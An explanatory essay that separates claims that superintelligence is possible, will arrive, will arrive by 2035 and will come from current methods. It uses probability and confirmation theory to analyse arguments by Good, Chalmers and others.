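# Separating claims that superintelligence is possible, will arrive, will arrive soon and will come from current methods

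## The four claims and how they nest

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People often argue about whether it is coming, but that question mixes at least four claims: that superintelligence is possible, that it will arrive at some time, that it will arrive soon, and that it will come from the methods behind today's AI systems. Each claim goes further than the one before, so it needs additional evidence. A physicist may accept that the machine is possible but doubt that anyone will ever build it, and an engineer may expect it within ten years but doubt that today's methods will produce it.

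### What counts as superintelligence

Published definitions of superintelligence agree that it would exceed human intelligence but differ on by how much. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures, describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The philosopher David Chalmers sets a higher threshold in *The Singularity* (2010), where a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A forecast based on the petition's definition may be badly wrong under Chalmers's.

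All three definitions require breadth, so a program that only plays chess or only proves theorems does not qualify, however strong it is. None of them specifies how the machine works, so the method needs a separate claim. The machine might be a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text and usually train further to follow instructions, reason and act. It might also be something nobody has thought of yet.

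Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, is a lower bar than superintelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the human standard and tests ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57 per cent overall and zero for storing new long-term memories.

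Other definitions lead to different conclusions about the same systems. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check whether five families of definition support the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family that measures task performance supported it. Definitions based on human ability testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and those based on replacing human labour were inconclusive without evidence about jobs. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact tally should be treated with some caution, but the basic finding that these definitions measure different things hardly depends on it.

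A machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all tasks also matches humans at most of them, so a superintelligence would count as AGI, but an AGI need not be a superintelligence. An argument that AGI will arrive by 2030 therefore doesn't establish when superintelligence will arrive. The definition of superintelligence also has to stay the same from one claim to the next. A speaker who defends the possibility of a machine that beats most professionals, and then predicts one that exceeds us as far as we exceed mice, is making claims about two different kinds of machine.

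### The claims in order of strength

"Soon" is too vague to be true or false, so it needs a date. Let it mean "by the end of 2035". That is close to the horizon in the petition, according to which many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade". With the date fixed, the four claims run from weakest to strongest:

- The possibility claim: building a superintelligence is consistent with the laws of nature.
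- The arrival claim: someone will build a superintelligence at some time, with no date given.
- The timing claim: someone will build a superintelligence by the end of 2035.
- The technology claim: someone will build a superintelligence by the end of 2035, and by current methods.

("Someone" includes AI systems, should they end up doing the building.)

The possibility claim is about what philosophers call physical possibility, which Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner (2021), in *The Epistemology of Modality*, define as consistency with the laws of nature. Practical possibility is narrower, because it also holds fixed circumstances such as the money, skills and equipment at hand. Nobody can now travel from Rome to New York in under three hours, but no law of physics prevents it. Similarly, a superintelligence could be physically possible even if no laboratory on Earth can build one today. People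 also say "it's possible" to mean that, for all they know, something is true, and they can say this truthfully even about something the laws of nature forbid.

"Current methods" means the techniques behind today's leading AI systems. Some people use the term narrowly, for only LLMs and the usual further training, while others use it broadly, for any large neural network that learns from data. A broader reading makes the technology claim weaker and more easily true, so two people who have not stated their readings may be arguing about different claims. The examples that follow use the narrow reading.

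The claims are nested, so each stronger one entails every weaker one. The technology claim, that someone will build a superintelligence by the end of 2035 using current methods, entails the timing claim, that someone will build one by the end of 2035. The timing claim in turn entails the arrival claim, that someone will build one at some time.

If superintelligence will arrive, then it is possible. This inference relies on a principle of logic rather than on dropping words from the claim. The principle, which Mallozzi and her co-authors call the T axiom, is that whatever is necessary is true. Suppose someone builds a superintelligence even though superintelligence is impossible. If it is impossible, then necessarily nobody ever builds one. By the axiom, nobody ever builds one, which contradicts the supposition. By the same argument, anything that happens is possible.

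The weaker claims do not entail the stronger ones, and one conceivable future is enough to show this at each step. If the first superintelligence appears in 2060, the arrival claim is true but the timing claim is false. If it appears in 2033 and works on a principle unrelated to LLMs, the timing claim is true but the technology claim is false.

Something can be possible and still never exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* gives the examples of a solid gold sphere and a uranium sphere, each a mile across. Neither exists. The uranium sphere cannot exist, because so much uranium in one place would set off a chain reaction. Nothing forbids the gold sphere, but in all likelihood nobody will ever make one. Superintelligence could turn out to be like the gold sphere. The petition calls for keeping it unbuilt, at least for a time, by prohibiting development until scientists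 broadly agree that it can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. A prohibition that held permanently would make the arrival claim false but leave the possibility claim true.

Refuting one of these claims also refutes every stronger claim, but not the weaker ones. Proof that superintelligence is impossible would refute all four, while proof that LLMs will not reach it by the end of 2035 would refute only the technology claim.

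The nesting also depends on the exact wording. "Current methods will lead to superintelligence eventually" sounds like the technology claim but lacks its date. It entails arrival and possibility but not timing, because current methods might not succeed until 2050. The timing claim does not entail it either. The choice of date matters too, because arrival "by the end of 2030" is a stronger claim than arrival "by the end of 2035" and entails it.

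### Degrees of belief

Nobody is certain about all four claims, so we have to ask how probable each one is. Probability here means a person's degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), because we can't rerun the century many times and count how often superintelligence arrives. For example, someone who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely has a degree of belief of 0.7 that it will rain.

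Jeffrey (2004), in *Subjective Probability*, measures such confidence by the price a person thinks is right for a bet. Someone who thinks one dollar is exactly the right price for a ticket that pays ten dollars if there was once life on Mars gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.1. If the same person thinks one cent is the right price for a ten-dollar ticket on intelligent life there, that hypothesis has a probability of 0.001. Both figures are matters of judgment, but the second can never be higher than the first, because any intelligent life would also be life.

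Under the conjunction rule, two things together are never more probable than either one alone. Rain and a late bus tomorrow cannot be more likely than rain. As Tversky and Kahneman (1983) explain in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, this is because every way for both things to happen is also a way for each one to happen. The rule holds whether or not the two things influence each other, and whatever probabilities a person starts with. The technology claim joins a date to a method, so it cannot be more probable than the timing claim. By the same reasoning, timing cannot be more probable than arrival, or arrival more probable than possibility.

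Someone who breaks the rule will accept a set of trades in Jeffrey's tickets that is certain to lose money. Suppose Ben gives the timing claim 0.50 and the arrival claim 0.40. He will then pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if someone builds a superintelligence by the end of 2035, and he will sell for 40 cents a ticket worth a dollar if someone builds one at any time. A trader who takes both deals starts 10 cents ahead. If superintelligence arrives by the end of 2035, each owes the other a dollar and the debts cancel. If it arrives later, Ben owes the trader a dollar and gets nothing back. If it never arrives, nobody owes anything. Ben loses money in every case, and he can work this out before anyone learns anything about AI.

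The bet is a way to expose an inconsistency, and real tickets would be hard to settle. Jeffrey concedes this about Mars, since the truth may not come out in the holder's lifetime. A ticket on the arrival claim has no deadline after which it loses. Jeffrey replies that the laws of probability ought to be the same for planets as for ball games, on which people do bet and collect.

Conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. A bus that is late one morning in ten may be late one morning in two given snow. Jeffrey's version is a bet that is called off, with the price refunded, if the supposition turns out false. Conditional and ordinary probabilities fit together by the product rule:

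P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B)

If the chance of snow is 0.2 and the chance of a late bus given snow is 0.5, the chance of snow and a late bus is 0.1.

The rule for conditional probability is simpler when claims are nested. Because the technology claim includes the timing claim, the probability that both are true is just the probability of the technology claim. The probability of the technology claim given the timing claim is therefore the probability of the technology claim divided by the probability of the timing claim. If the technology claim is true, the timing claim is certain.

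These rules don't determine what probability to give each claim. As Tversky and Kahneman put it, probability theory only constrains the relations among probabilities, and people with different knowledge may give different probabilities to the same event. So two people can each be consistent and still disagree about all four claims.

### An example with five cases

The easiest way to keep four nested probabilities in order is to start from cases that cannot overlap. Suppose Ana divides the future of superintelligence into five such cases. Exactly one must turn out true, so her probabilities add up to 1. Her numbers are illustrative and don't come from a survey or model.

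| Case | Probability | Technology | Timing | Arrival | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon, by current methods | 0.25 | true | true | true | true |
| Soon, by other methods | 0.10 | false | true | true | true |
| Later, by any method | 0.45 | false | false | true | true |
| Possible but never built | 0.10 | false | false | false | true |
| Impossible | 0.10 | false | false | false | false |
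| Total for each claim | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The totals come from adding the probabilities of separate cases. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, the probability that the man in the next seat on a plane is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed. Likewise, Ana's probability for the timing claim is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. Adding the 0.45 for a later arrival gives 0.80 for the arrival claim, and adding the 0.10 for "possible but never built" gives 0.90 for the possibility claim. Each weaker claim covers every case the stronger one does and at least one more, so totals computed this way cannot break the conjunction rule.

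Her conditional probabilities follow by division. Given that superintelligence is possible, the chance that it ever arrives is 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. Given that it arrives, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2035 is 0.35/0.80, or about 0.44. Given that it arrives by then, the chance that current methods produced it is 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71.

Ana's answer to whether superintelligence is coming depends on which claim she thinks the question is about. She says "probably" about arrival, "probably not" about timing, and "probably not" more firmly about the technology claim. If one journalist printed the first answer and another the last, readers would think they came from two opponents. She gives the technology claim a 0.75 probability of being false, but only 0.10 of that 0.75 comes from the case in which superintelligence is impossible.

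The 0.45 for "later, by any method" includes futures in which current methods succeed after 2035, so it must be divided further to find Ana's probability that current methods ever succeed. If she assigned 0.15 to those futures, that probability would be 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. This is higher than her 0.35 for the timing claim, but the two are consistent because neither claim entails the other.

### Harm is a further claim

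The claim that superintelligence would harm humanity is separate from these four and does not follow from them, even if all four are true. The Future of Life Institute lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction. Chalmers says that machines more intelligent than humans might bring a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, but also an end to the human race.

How claims about harm relate to the four again depends on their wording. "Superintelligence will wipe out humanity" entails that superintelligence arrives, so Ana cannot consistently give it a probability above 0.80. Someone who thinks nobody will ever build superintelligence can still be very confident that "if anyone builds superintelligence, it will wipe out humanity", because that claim does not entail arrival. "AI will do terrible damage" does not require superintelligence at all. In their paper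 on defining AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI that can engineer a pandemic and AI that can attack power grids may arrive before AGI.

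## How to restate an argument as separate claims

Few arguments about superintelligence keep the four claims apart. A speaker may begin with what machines could do, go on to what they will do and end with a date, all within three sentences. Here is an invented example:

> Machines can be more intelligent than we are, because there is nothing magical about the brain. This technology gets better every month. So superintelligence will soon be here.

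Six steps turn a passage like this into claims that we can judge one at a time.

### The six steps

The first step is to mark every "can", "will", "soon" and "this technology", along with equivalent phrases such as "within reach" or "these models". "Can" usually introduces a possibility claim, "will" an arrival claim, "soon" a timing claim and "this technology" a claim about method. These words are only clues, because people use them loosely. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found that predictions of what "can" happen tend to describe extreme outcomes, which people nevertheless believe to be probable. In experiments that Juanchich et al. describe, people predicting what "will" happen tended to pick the lowest outcome in a range. That outcome had only a 5 to 10 per cent chance, although "will" suggests near certainty. It therefore helps to ask anyone who says "will" what probability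 they have in mind.

The next step is to fix the level of capability. The example moves from machines "more intelligent than we are" to superintelligence, which is a much higher bar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of experts. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Even when the definition stayed the same, framing the question differently could move the estimates by 10 to 15 years. A shared definition won't end every dispute, however. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

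A description of the machine can also add a claim. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports a Swedish survey that sensibly asked respondents whether something would happen, and asked when only if they said yes. But it asked about superintelligent machines "that become impossible for humans to control", so anyone who expected superintelligence to stay under control had to answer no, just like someone who expected no superintelligence at all.

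The next step is to replace "soon" with a year and state what has to happen by then. The timing claim concerns only when a laboratory builds a superintelligence, which might be years before most people can use it. In the example, "soon" can become "by the end of 2035" if the speaker accepts that date.

After that, say which kind of possibility "can" refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten uses of "cannot", which are true for different reasons. Nobody can be both married and a bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature rules it out. You cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked. Three kinds of possibility matter most here:

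- Logical possibility is consistency with the laws of logic. A spaceship that outruns light is possible in this sense.
- Physical possibility, the sense that the possibility claim uses, rules that spaceship out.
- Feasibility is possibility with the time, money, computing power and other resources that people can foresee having.

An argument against one kind of claim may not affect another. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) answers a paper that claimed to prove that AGI through learning is intractable, meaning roughly that the computation would grow too fast for any realistic computer to finish. Even a sound proof would show only that one route to AGI is infeasible, and AGI could still be physically possible. The reply identifies a gap in the proof. The original paper's introduction concerns a particular distribution of situations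 and behaviours, but the proof depends on allowing any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A learning problem can be intractable in general and still be manageable for data with the right structure. The reply does not prove that AGI through learning is feasible, and it acknowledges that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

The fifth step is to separate conditional claims from flat ones. "A machine will pass the Turing test by 2000" is flat. "If someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run, it will cause mass unemployment" is conditional, so the absence of such an AI does not refute it. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count both as predictions because both limit what we should expect to see. Flat forecasts often depend on a condition. Sarma and colleagues, for example, state that their analysis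 largely assumes investment and improvement will continue on roughly their present course. Leaving out such an assumption when repeating a forecast makes the claim stronger than the original.

The last step is to list the unstated premises that connect one claim to the next. Armstrong and colleagues recommend this because it shows where the disagreement lies, and they allow premises that the speaker never consciously used. Their example is the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a formal system cannot prove certain truths about itself. They suggest his hidden premise is that a real computer program is more like an ideal reasoner that instantly proves everything its rules allow than like a person. Someone can accept all of Lucas's mathematics and still reject that premise.

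A short summary of an argument can leave out a premise. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, groups ten speakers under the label "No credible near-term path to superintelligence". It summarizes their view as saying that progress is narrow and gradual, with no visible path to "sudden human-level AGI". But gradual progress might still reach superintelligence by 2035. The label follows from the summary only if we add the premise that gradual progress would take longer than that.

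With these steps done, the example about the brain becomes four claims, each with a premise for someone to defend:

| Claim | What the speaker still has to defend |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is physically possible | Physical processes can far exceed the brain's abilities, as well as match them |
| Someone will build it | People will keep trying, and nothing will stop them for good |
| Someone will build it by the end of 2035 | Progress will be fast enough to cover the remaining distance by then |
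| Someone will build it by then with LLMs | The monthly improvements will extend to nearly all intellectual tasks |

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version of it

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for superintelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument is an early statement of what people now call recursive self-improvement.

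The explosion is a conditional claim that if someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, much more intelligent ones will follow. Good also made an unconditional claim with a date. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention humans need make. By the conjunction rule, he was committed to at least that much confidence in each prediction. The century ended without the machine, which refuted the dated claim but not the conditional one. Good also held that designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, but the explosion argument does not depend on this.

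Chalmers restated the argument in 2010 using three levels of capability. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

| Chalmers's wording | Restated |
|---|---|
| There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters) | Unless something intervenes, AI will exist within centuries |
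| If there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters) | If AI exists, then unless something intervenes, AI+ will follow within decades |
| If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters) | If AI+ exists, then unless something intervenes, AI++ will follow within decades |
| There will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters) | Unless something intervenes, AI++ will exist within centuries, with perhaps a century more to spare |

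Chalmers set these time limits himself, and he adds that their precise values are not too important. They date the conclusion very loosely. If "centuries" means three, a superintelligence that first appeared in 2300 would fit it. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He was therefore arguing for superintelligence while doubting that it would come by 2035.

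The conclusion uses the word "will", but "absent defeaters" makes it conditional. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war and a ban on the research. To reach the arrival claim, we have to add that no defeater will permanently block superintelligence. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation or active prevention, but he finds it far from obvious that there will be any obstacle.

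The argument also relies on more than physical possibility. Its premises are that humans, and later machines, will have the capacity to take each step, which is closer to feasibility. Chalmers admits that the line between lacking a capacity and being unable to use it is blurry. If energy ran short before anyone built AI+, one reader might call the shortage a defeater, while another might conclude that humans never had the capacity, so the premise was false.

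Chalmers spells out most of the premises that other writers leave unstated. The step from AI to AI+ needs an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. The step to AI++ needs a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis could fail through diminishing returns. If a 10 per cent gain led to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the total improvement would never reach 22 per cent, which is far less than the gap between a mouse and a human.

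No premise specifies a technology. Chalmers supports the possibility of AI by appeal to brain emulation and evolution, but he says these arguments don't show how people will first achieve it. He mentions brain emulation (copying the brain's workings in a computer), artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning, and doubts only direct programming. The argument does require an extendible method, which limits the options slightly. Emulating a brain more accurately does not by itself make it more intelligent, so emulation would have to be combined with another method. But the conclusion could still be true whether LLMs succeed or fail completely.

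### Are the terms too loose?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York before publication and complained that Chalmers had not properly defined AI, AI+ or AI++. Pigliucci also objected that if anything could count as a defeater, the argument amounts to saying that something will happen unless it doesn't. Chalmers answers much of this in the published version, where he defines the three levels and explicitly denies that a defeater is just anything that would prevent superintelligence. For example, if humans turned out to be unable to build AI+, that would make a premise false rather than count as a defeater. Scarce resources remain a borderline case, so the complaint still has some force.

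Pigliucci also objected that Chalmers extrapolated from the growth of computing power. Brown replied in *The Singularity, Again* that the argument does not depend on such extrapolation. The 2010 article supports Brown's reply, because in it Chalmers considers software the main bottleneck and hardware trends a poor guide. Before adding an unstated premise to someone's argument, we should check whether the argument works without it.

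Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on his article, and several of those exchanges depend on the dates. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that human-level AI was a long way off. Chalmers replied that this might cast doubt on its arrival within years, or perhaps decades, but hardly within centuries. He noted that "tighter readings are also possible", but his reply to Aleksander doesn't defend those readings. Changing "within centuries" to "within ten years" makes the conclusion much more interesting, but it also requires much more evidence.

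The economist Robin Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that even a loose deadline rules this out. At three IQ points a decade, scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which might be enough for AI+ but not AI++. The deadline therefore keeps the claim from being trivial, even though it allows centuries.

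Daniel Dennett's worry about the level of capability was that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be biased towards human abilities. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about. That is a fair defence of the argument's importance, but two observers would still need to agree on specific tasks to determine whether a particular machine has passed the threshold.

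### Mowshowitz's three pills

In *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz sorts people by what they expect AI to be able to do. People who take the "AI pill" accept what AI can already do. Those who take the "AGI pill" also expect that it will be able to do a lot more, and those who take the "ASI pill" (for artificial superintelligence) expect that it will do approximately everything better than you "within our natural lifetimes". He thinks it is reasonable to stop at the AGI pill or go on to the ASI pill, but not to stop earlier.

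Mowshowitz's categories only partly match the four claims, because his are ordered by capability, while the four claims keep capability fixed and move from possibility to arrival, date and method. The AI pill concerns the present and matches none of the four. The AGI pill is a prediction about machines less capable than superintelligence. The ASI pill comes closest to a timing claim, but its date depends on the reader. For a healthy twenty-year-old, "within our natural lifetimes" may mean by about 2090, while for someone of eighty-five it may mean by the mid-2030s. Its standard also depends on the reader, because a machine could do everything better than you without far exceeding the best humans. Elsewhere in the essay, Mowshowitz clearly expects intelligence to go well beyond the human level, so a fair restatement would use the higher standard.

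People who stop at the AGI pill may be rejecting different claims. One might think intelligence tops out near the human level, and so deny that superintelligence is possible. Another might expect a shortage of chips to stop progress permanently, and so deny that superintelligence will arrive. A third might expect it in 2150 and deny only that anyone now alive will see it. Evidence that would persuade one of them could be irrelevant to the others.

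Mowshowitz describes the reasonable AGI-only view as the belief that current techniques and resources "will not fully 'get there'" and that AI capabilities will probably top out before superintelligence. These are separate claims, and the second follows from the first only if nobody finds a better method than the current ones.

### A grid for date and method

The four nested claims can't be used to state that current methods will eventually produce superintelligence, or to deny it, because the only claim about method also specifies a date. A grid that treats date and method separately solves this problem. Each cell describes how the first superintelligence arrives, and the numbers are Ana's illustrative probabilities from the earlier example.

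| | By current methods | By other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2035 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| After 2035 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The remaining 0.20 covers the futures in which superintelligence never arrives. The timing claim is the top row, and "current methods, at any date" is the left-hand column. The technology claim is the top-left cell, where they overlap. Each also includes a cell that the other leaves out, so neither entails the other. The arrival claim covers the whole grid.

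We can identify a speaker's position by asking which cells they rule out. Someone who says that LLMs are a dead end rules out the left-hand column but may still expect superintelligence by 2035. Someone who says that superintelligence is at least fifty years away rules out the top row but may think that LLMs will eventually produce it. Both might tell a journalist that "today's AI isn't about to become superintelligent", because both rule out the top-left cell, but they disagree about much of the rest.

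LLMs could do the research that leads to a machine built on a different principle. Whether that future belongs in the left-hand column depends on what "current methods" means, so the speaker has to define the term before filling in the grid.

### When the restatement is finished

A restatement is finished when it passes two tests. The first is whether you can describe, for each claim in the nested order, a future in which it is true but the next stronger claim is false. If you can't, you may have written the same claim twice, or included part of the stronger claim in the weaker one. For example, someone might restate the possibility claim as "we are on course to build superintelligence". It is hard to describe a future in which that is true but nobody ever builds it, unless something changes our course. This wording adds a prediction to what should be a claim about the laws of nature.

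The other test is whether two readers who disagree about a claim would agree on what would settle it. For the timing claim, they need to agree on a date and on the tasks the machine must complete by then. The ASI pill, as Mowshowitz words it, fails this test because its deadline depends on the reader's age. But he also asks people who stop at AGI to write down the least impressive thing they think AI will never do, which gives both sides something to watch for.

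Readers may agree on what would settle a claim long before anything settles it. A working superintelligence would confirm the arrival claim, but no single year without one could refute it. A proof that the laws of nature forbid such a machine could refute the possibility claim, but a string of failed projects could not. If two readers accept these tests and still disagree about a claim, they are no longer disagreeing about its wording.

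## How evidence for one claim bears on the others

When an LLM does something nobody expected, people often treat the event as evidence for every claim about superintelligence at once. The technology claim (superintelligence by 2035 from current methods) entails the timing claim (superintelligence by 2035), and evidence that makes the first more probable usually makes the second more probable too. But evidence can also raise the probability of a claim while lowering the probability of something that claim entails, and evidence for a weaker claim can leave the probability of a stronger one unchanged or even refute the stronger claim. Confirmation theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how evidence bears on hypotheses, explains when each of these happens.

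### Two meanings of "confirm"

To say that evidence confirms a claim can mean that the claim is probable enough once we have the evidence, or that it is more probable than it was before. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished the two meanings. Yablo and Fitelson, in *When Confirmation Transmits*, write them like this, where H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence and Pr(H | E) is the probability of H given E:

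- Firmness: Pr(H | E) > t, where the threshold t is at least 1/2.
- Increase in firmness: Pr(H | E) > Pr(H).

"Support" means an increase in firmness, and a claim can have either property without the other. A positive test may raise the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, which is strong support for a claim that is still probably false. If the sky clears a little and the chance of rain drops from 0.95 to 0.80, rain is still firm although the evidence counts against it. Roche and Shogenji, in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, find it misleading to call the rain case confirmation at all, and they also study stricter meanings that require both properties. (Confusing the two may also help to explain why people sometimes judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts.)

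The difference matters when one claim entails another. In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, Hempel (1945) proposed conditions that any definition of confirmation should meet. Under one of them, the special consequence condition, evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything the hypothesis entails. His reason was that a consequence has no content beyond that of the hypothesis. If he was right, any evidence for the technology claim would also be evidence for the claims about timing, arrival and possibility.

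For firmness, the condition follows from the conjunction rule. If a claim's probability given the evidence is above the threshold, so is the probability of everything the claim entails.

The condition fails for support, as Yablo and Fitelson show with a pack of cards. You draw one card at random and learn that it is black. The probability that it is the ace of spades rises from 1/52 to 1/26. "It is the ace of spades" entails "it is an ace", but the probability of an ace doesn't change, because 4/52 equals 2/26. Learning the colour doubled the probability of each black ace and ruled out both red ones, so the total stayed the same.

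The weaker claim can also lose probability. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* describes a chess tournament with ten players, each equally likely to win:

| | Locals | Out-of-towners |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

Suppose you learn that a woman won. Three of the five women are from out of town, so the probability that an out-of-towner won rises from 5/10 to 3/5. A weaker claim is that the winner is an out-of-towner or a senior. Seven of the ten players fit it, but only three of the five women do, so its probability falls from 7/10 to 3/5. The evidence supports the stronger claim and counts against the weaker one. Both claims end up at 3/5, so both are firm at a threshold of 1/2, as the rule for firmness requires.

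Yablo and Fitelson constructed a more extreme example, in which the probability of the stronger claim rises from 0.01 to 0.50 while that of the weaker one falls from 0.99 to about 0.50. The conjunction rule still holds, because the weaker claim never becomes less probable than the stronger one. A much larger change in either probability would break the rule.

Scholars disagree about how Hempel came to propose the condition. Carnap thought he had unknowingly switched between the two meanings of "confirm". Huber (2007) defends him in *Hempel's Logic of Confirmation*. On Huber's reading, Hempel had firmness in mind but also wanted a concept that favours informative hypotheses, and he gave up the second concept when he saw that the two conflict. They conflict because a hypothesis that excludes more possibilities is more informative but less likely to be true. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*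 points out a difficulty for any reading based on firmness. Hempel wanted one black raven to confirm that all ravens are black, but one raven can hardly make that more probable than not.

Huber's conflict between informativeness and probability also applies to the four claims. The technology claim would be far more informative to an investor or a regulator than the possibility claim, and it is less probable for the same reason.

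### Passing support to stronger claims

People also reason in the other direction, from support for a weaker claim to support for a stronger one. For example, a speaker gives evidence that machines could surpass us and then treats it as evidence that they will do so by 2035. This inference would be justified if whatever confirms a claim also confirmed every stronger claim that entails it. Hempel called this principle the converse consequence condition and rejected it.

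Roche and Shogenji give a simple counterexample, again using cards. Learning that a card is a heart raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 1. "It is a diamond" is a stronger claim, since it entails "it is red", but the same evidence refutes it because a heart cannot be a diamond. Similarly, news that the first superintelligence will appear in 2060 would make it certain that superintelligence will arrive and refute the claim that it will arrive soon.

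Hempel himself argued that the converse condition, together with his other conditions, would let anything confirm anything. For example, the observation that some object is a raven confirms "this is a raven", since the observation entails it. By the converse condition, the observation also confirms the stronger claim "this is a raven and Hooke's law holds", where Hooke's law relates the stretch of a spring to the force on it. By the special consequence condition, it then confirms Hooke's law.

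The converse consequence condition leads to the same absurd result even without the special consequence condition. *The Converse Consequence Condition and Hempelian Qualitative Confirmation* (1999) derives that result from only the converse condition and the rule that evidence confirms whatever it entails. Huber gives a two-line proof that works for any subject. Suppose a bakery opens in Lyon. This entails, and so confirms, "either a bakery has opened in Lyon or superintelligence will arrive by 2035". The claim that superintelligence will arrive by 2035 also entails that statement so, by the converse condition, the bakery's opening confirms that superintelligence will arrive by 2035.

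Evidence for one claim does sometimes support a stronger claim. Hempel noted that scientists count the evidence for Kepler's laws of planetary motion as evidence for Newton's law of gravitation, which covers far more. Roche and Shogenji give the example of a trustworthy witness who reports that a card is red. The report makes it more probable that the card is a heart, because it bears on the suit only through the colour. Once you know whether the card is red, the report doesn't change the probability that it is a heart.

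A related difficulty is the problem of irrelevant conjunction. Suppose evidence supports a hypothesis H, and someone attaches an extra claim X that has no bearing on the evidence. Does the evidence support H and X together? Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, count X as irrelevant when the evidence is exactly as probable given H and X as it is given H alone. They prove that the combined claim does gain support, but less than H does:

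d(H and X, E) = Pr(X | H) × d(H, E)

Here d(H, E) is Pr(H | E) − Pr(H), the change that evidence E makes to the probability of H. The result holds because E is equally probable given H and given both H and X, so it multiplies both claims' probabilities by the same factor. The probability of H and X together starts at Pr(X | H) times the probability of H, so it changes by Pr(X | H) times as much.

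The formula applies to the four claims. Suppose a discovery in neuroscience is twice as probable if superintelligence is possible as if it is impossible, and has no other bearing on the claims. Ana, who gave the possibility claim a probability of 0.90, raises it to 0.947. The timing claim adds that someone succeeds by the end of 2035. Ana gave the timing claim 0.35, so her probability for that addition, given possibility, is 0.35/0.90, or about 0.39. The timing claim therefore rises by 0.39 × 0.047, or about 0.018, to 0.368. The technology claim, which started at 0.25, rises by about 0.013.

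Fitelson's earlier version of the solution, published in 2002, does not cover this case, because it requires X to be independent of both H and the evidence. A claim about when superintelligence will arrive is not independent of whether it is possible, since it can arrive only if it is possible. Hawthorne and Fitelson's weaker requirement allows this dependence.

Some people find it strange that evidence for a claim should also support that claim combined with an irrelevant addition. *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* objects that solutions of this kind only soften the conflict with intuition, and that they don't hold for every way of measuring support. In Ana's case, though, a small gain is hard to avoid. The discovery makes it less probable that superintelligence is impossible, so the remaining cases must together become more probable, and the discovery gives her no reason to exclude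 futures in which superintelligence arrives soon from that increase. The addition itself doesn't always become more probable. If X were "it will rain in Oslo tomorrow", the evidence would support the possibility claim and X together without making rain more probable.

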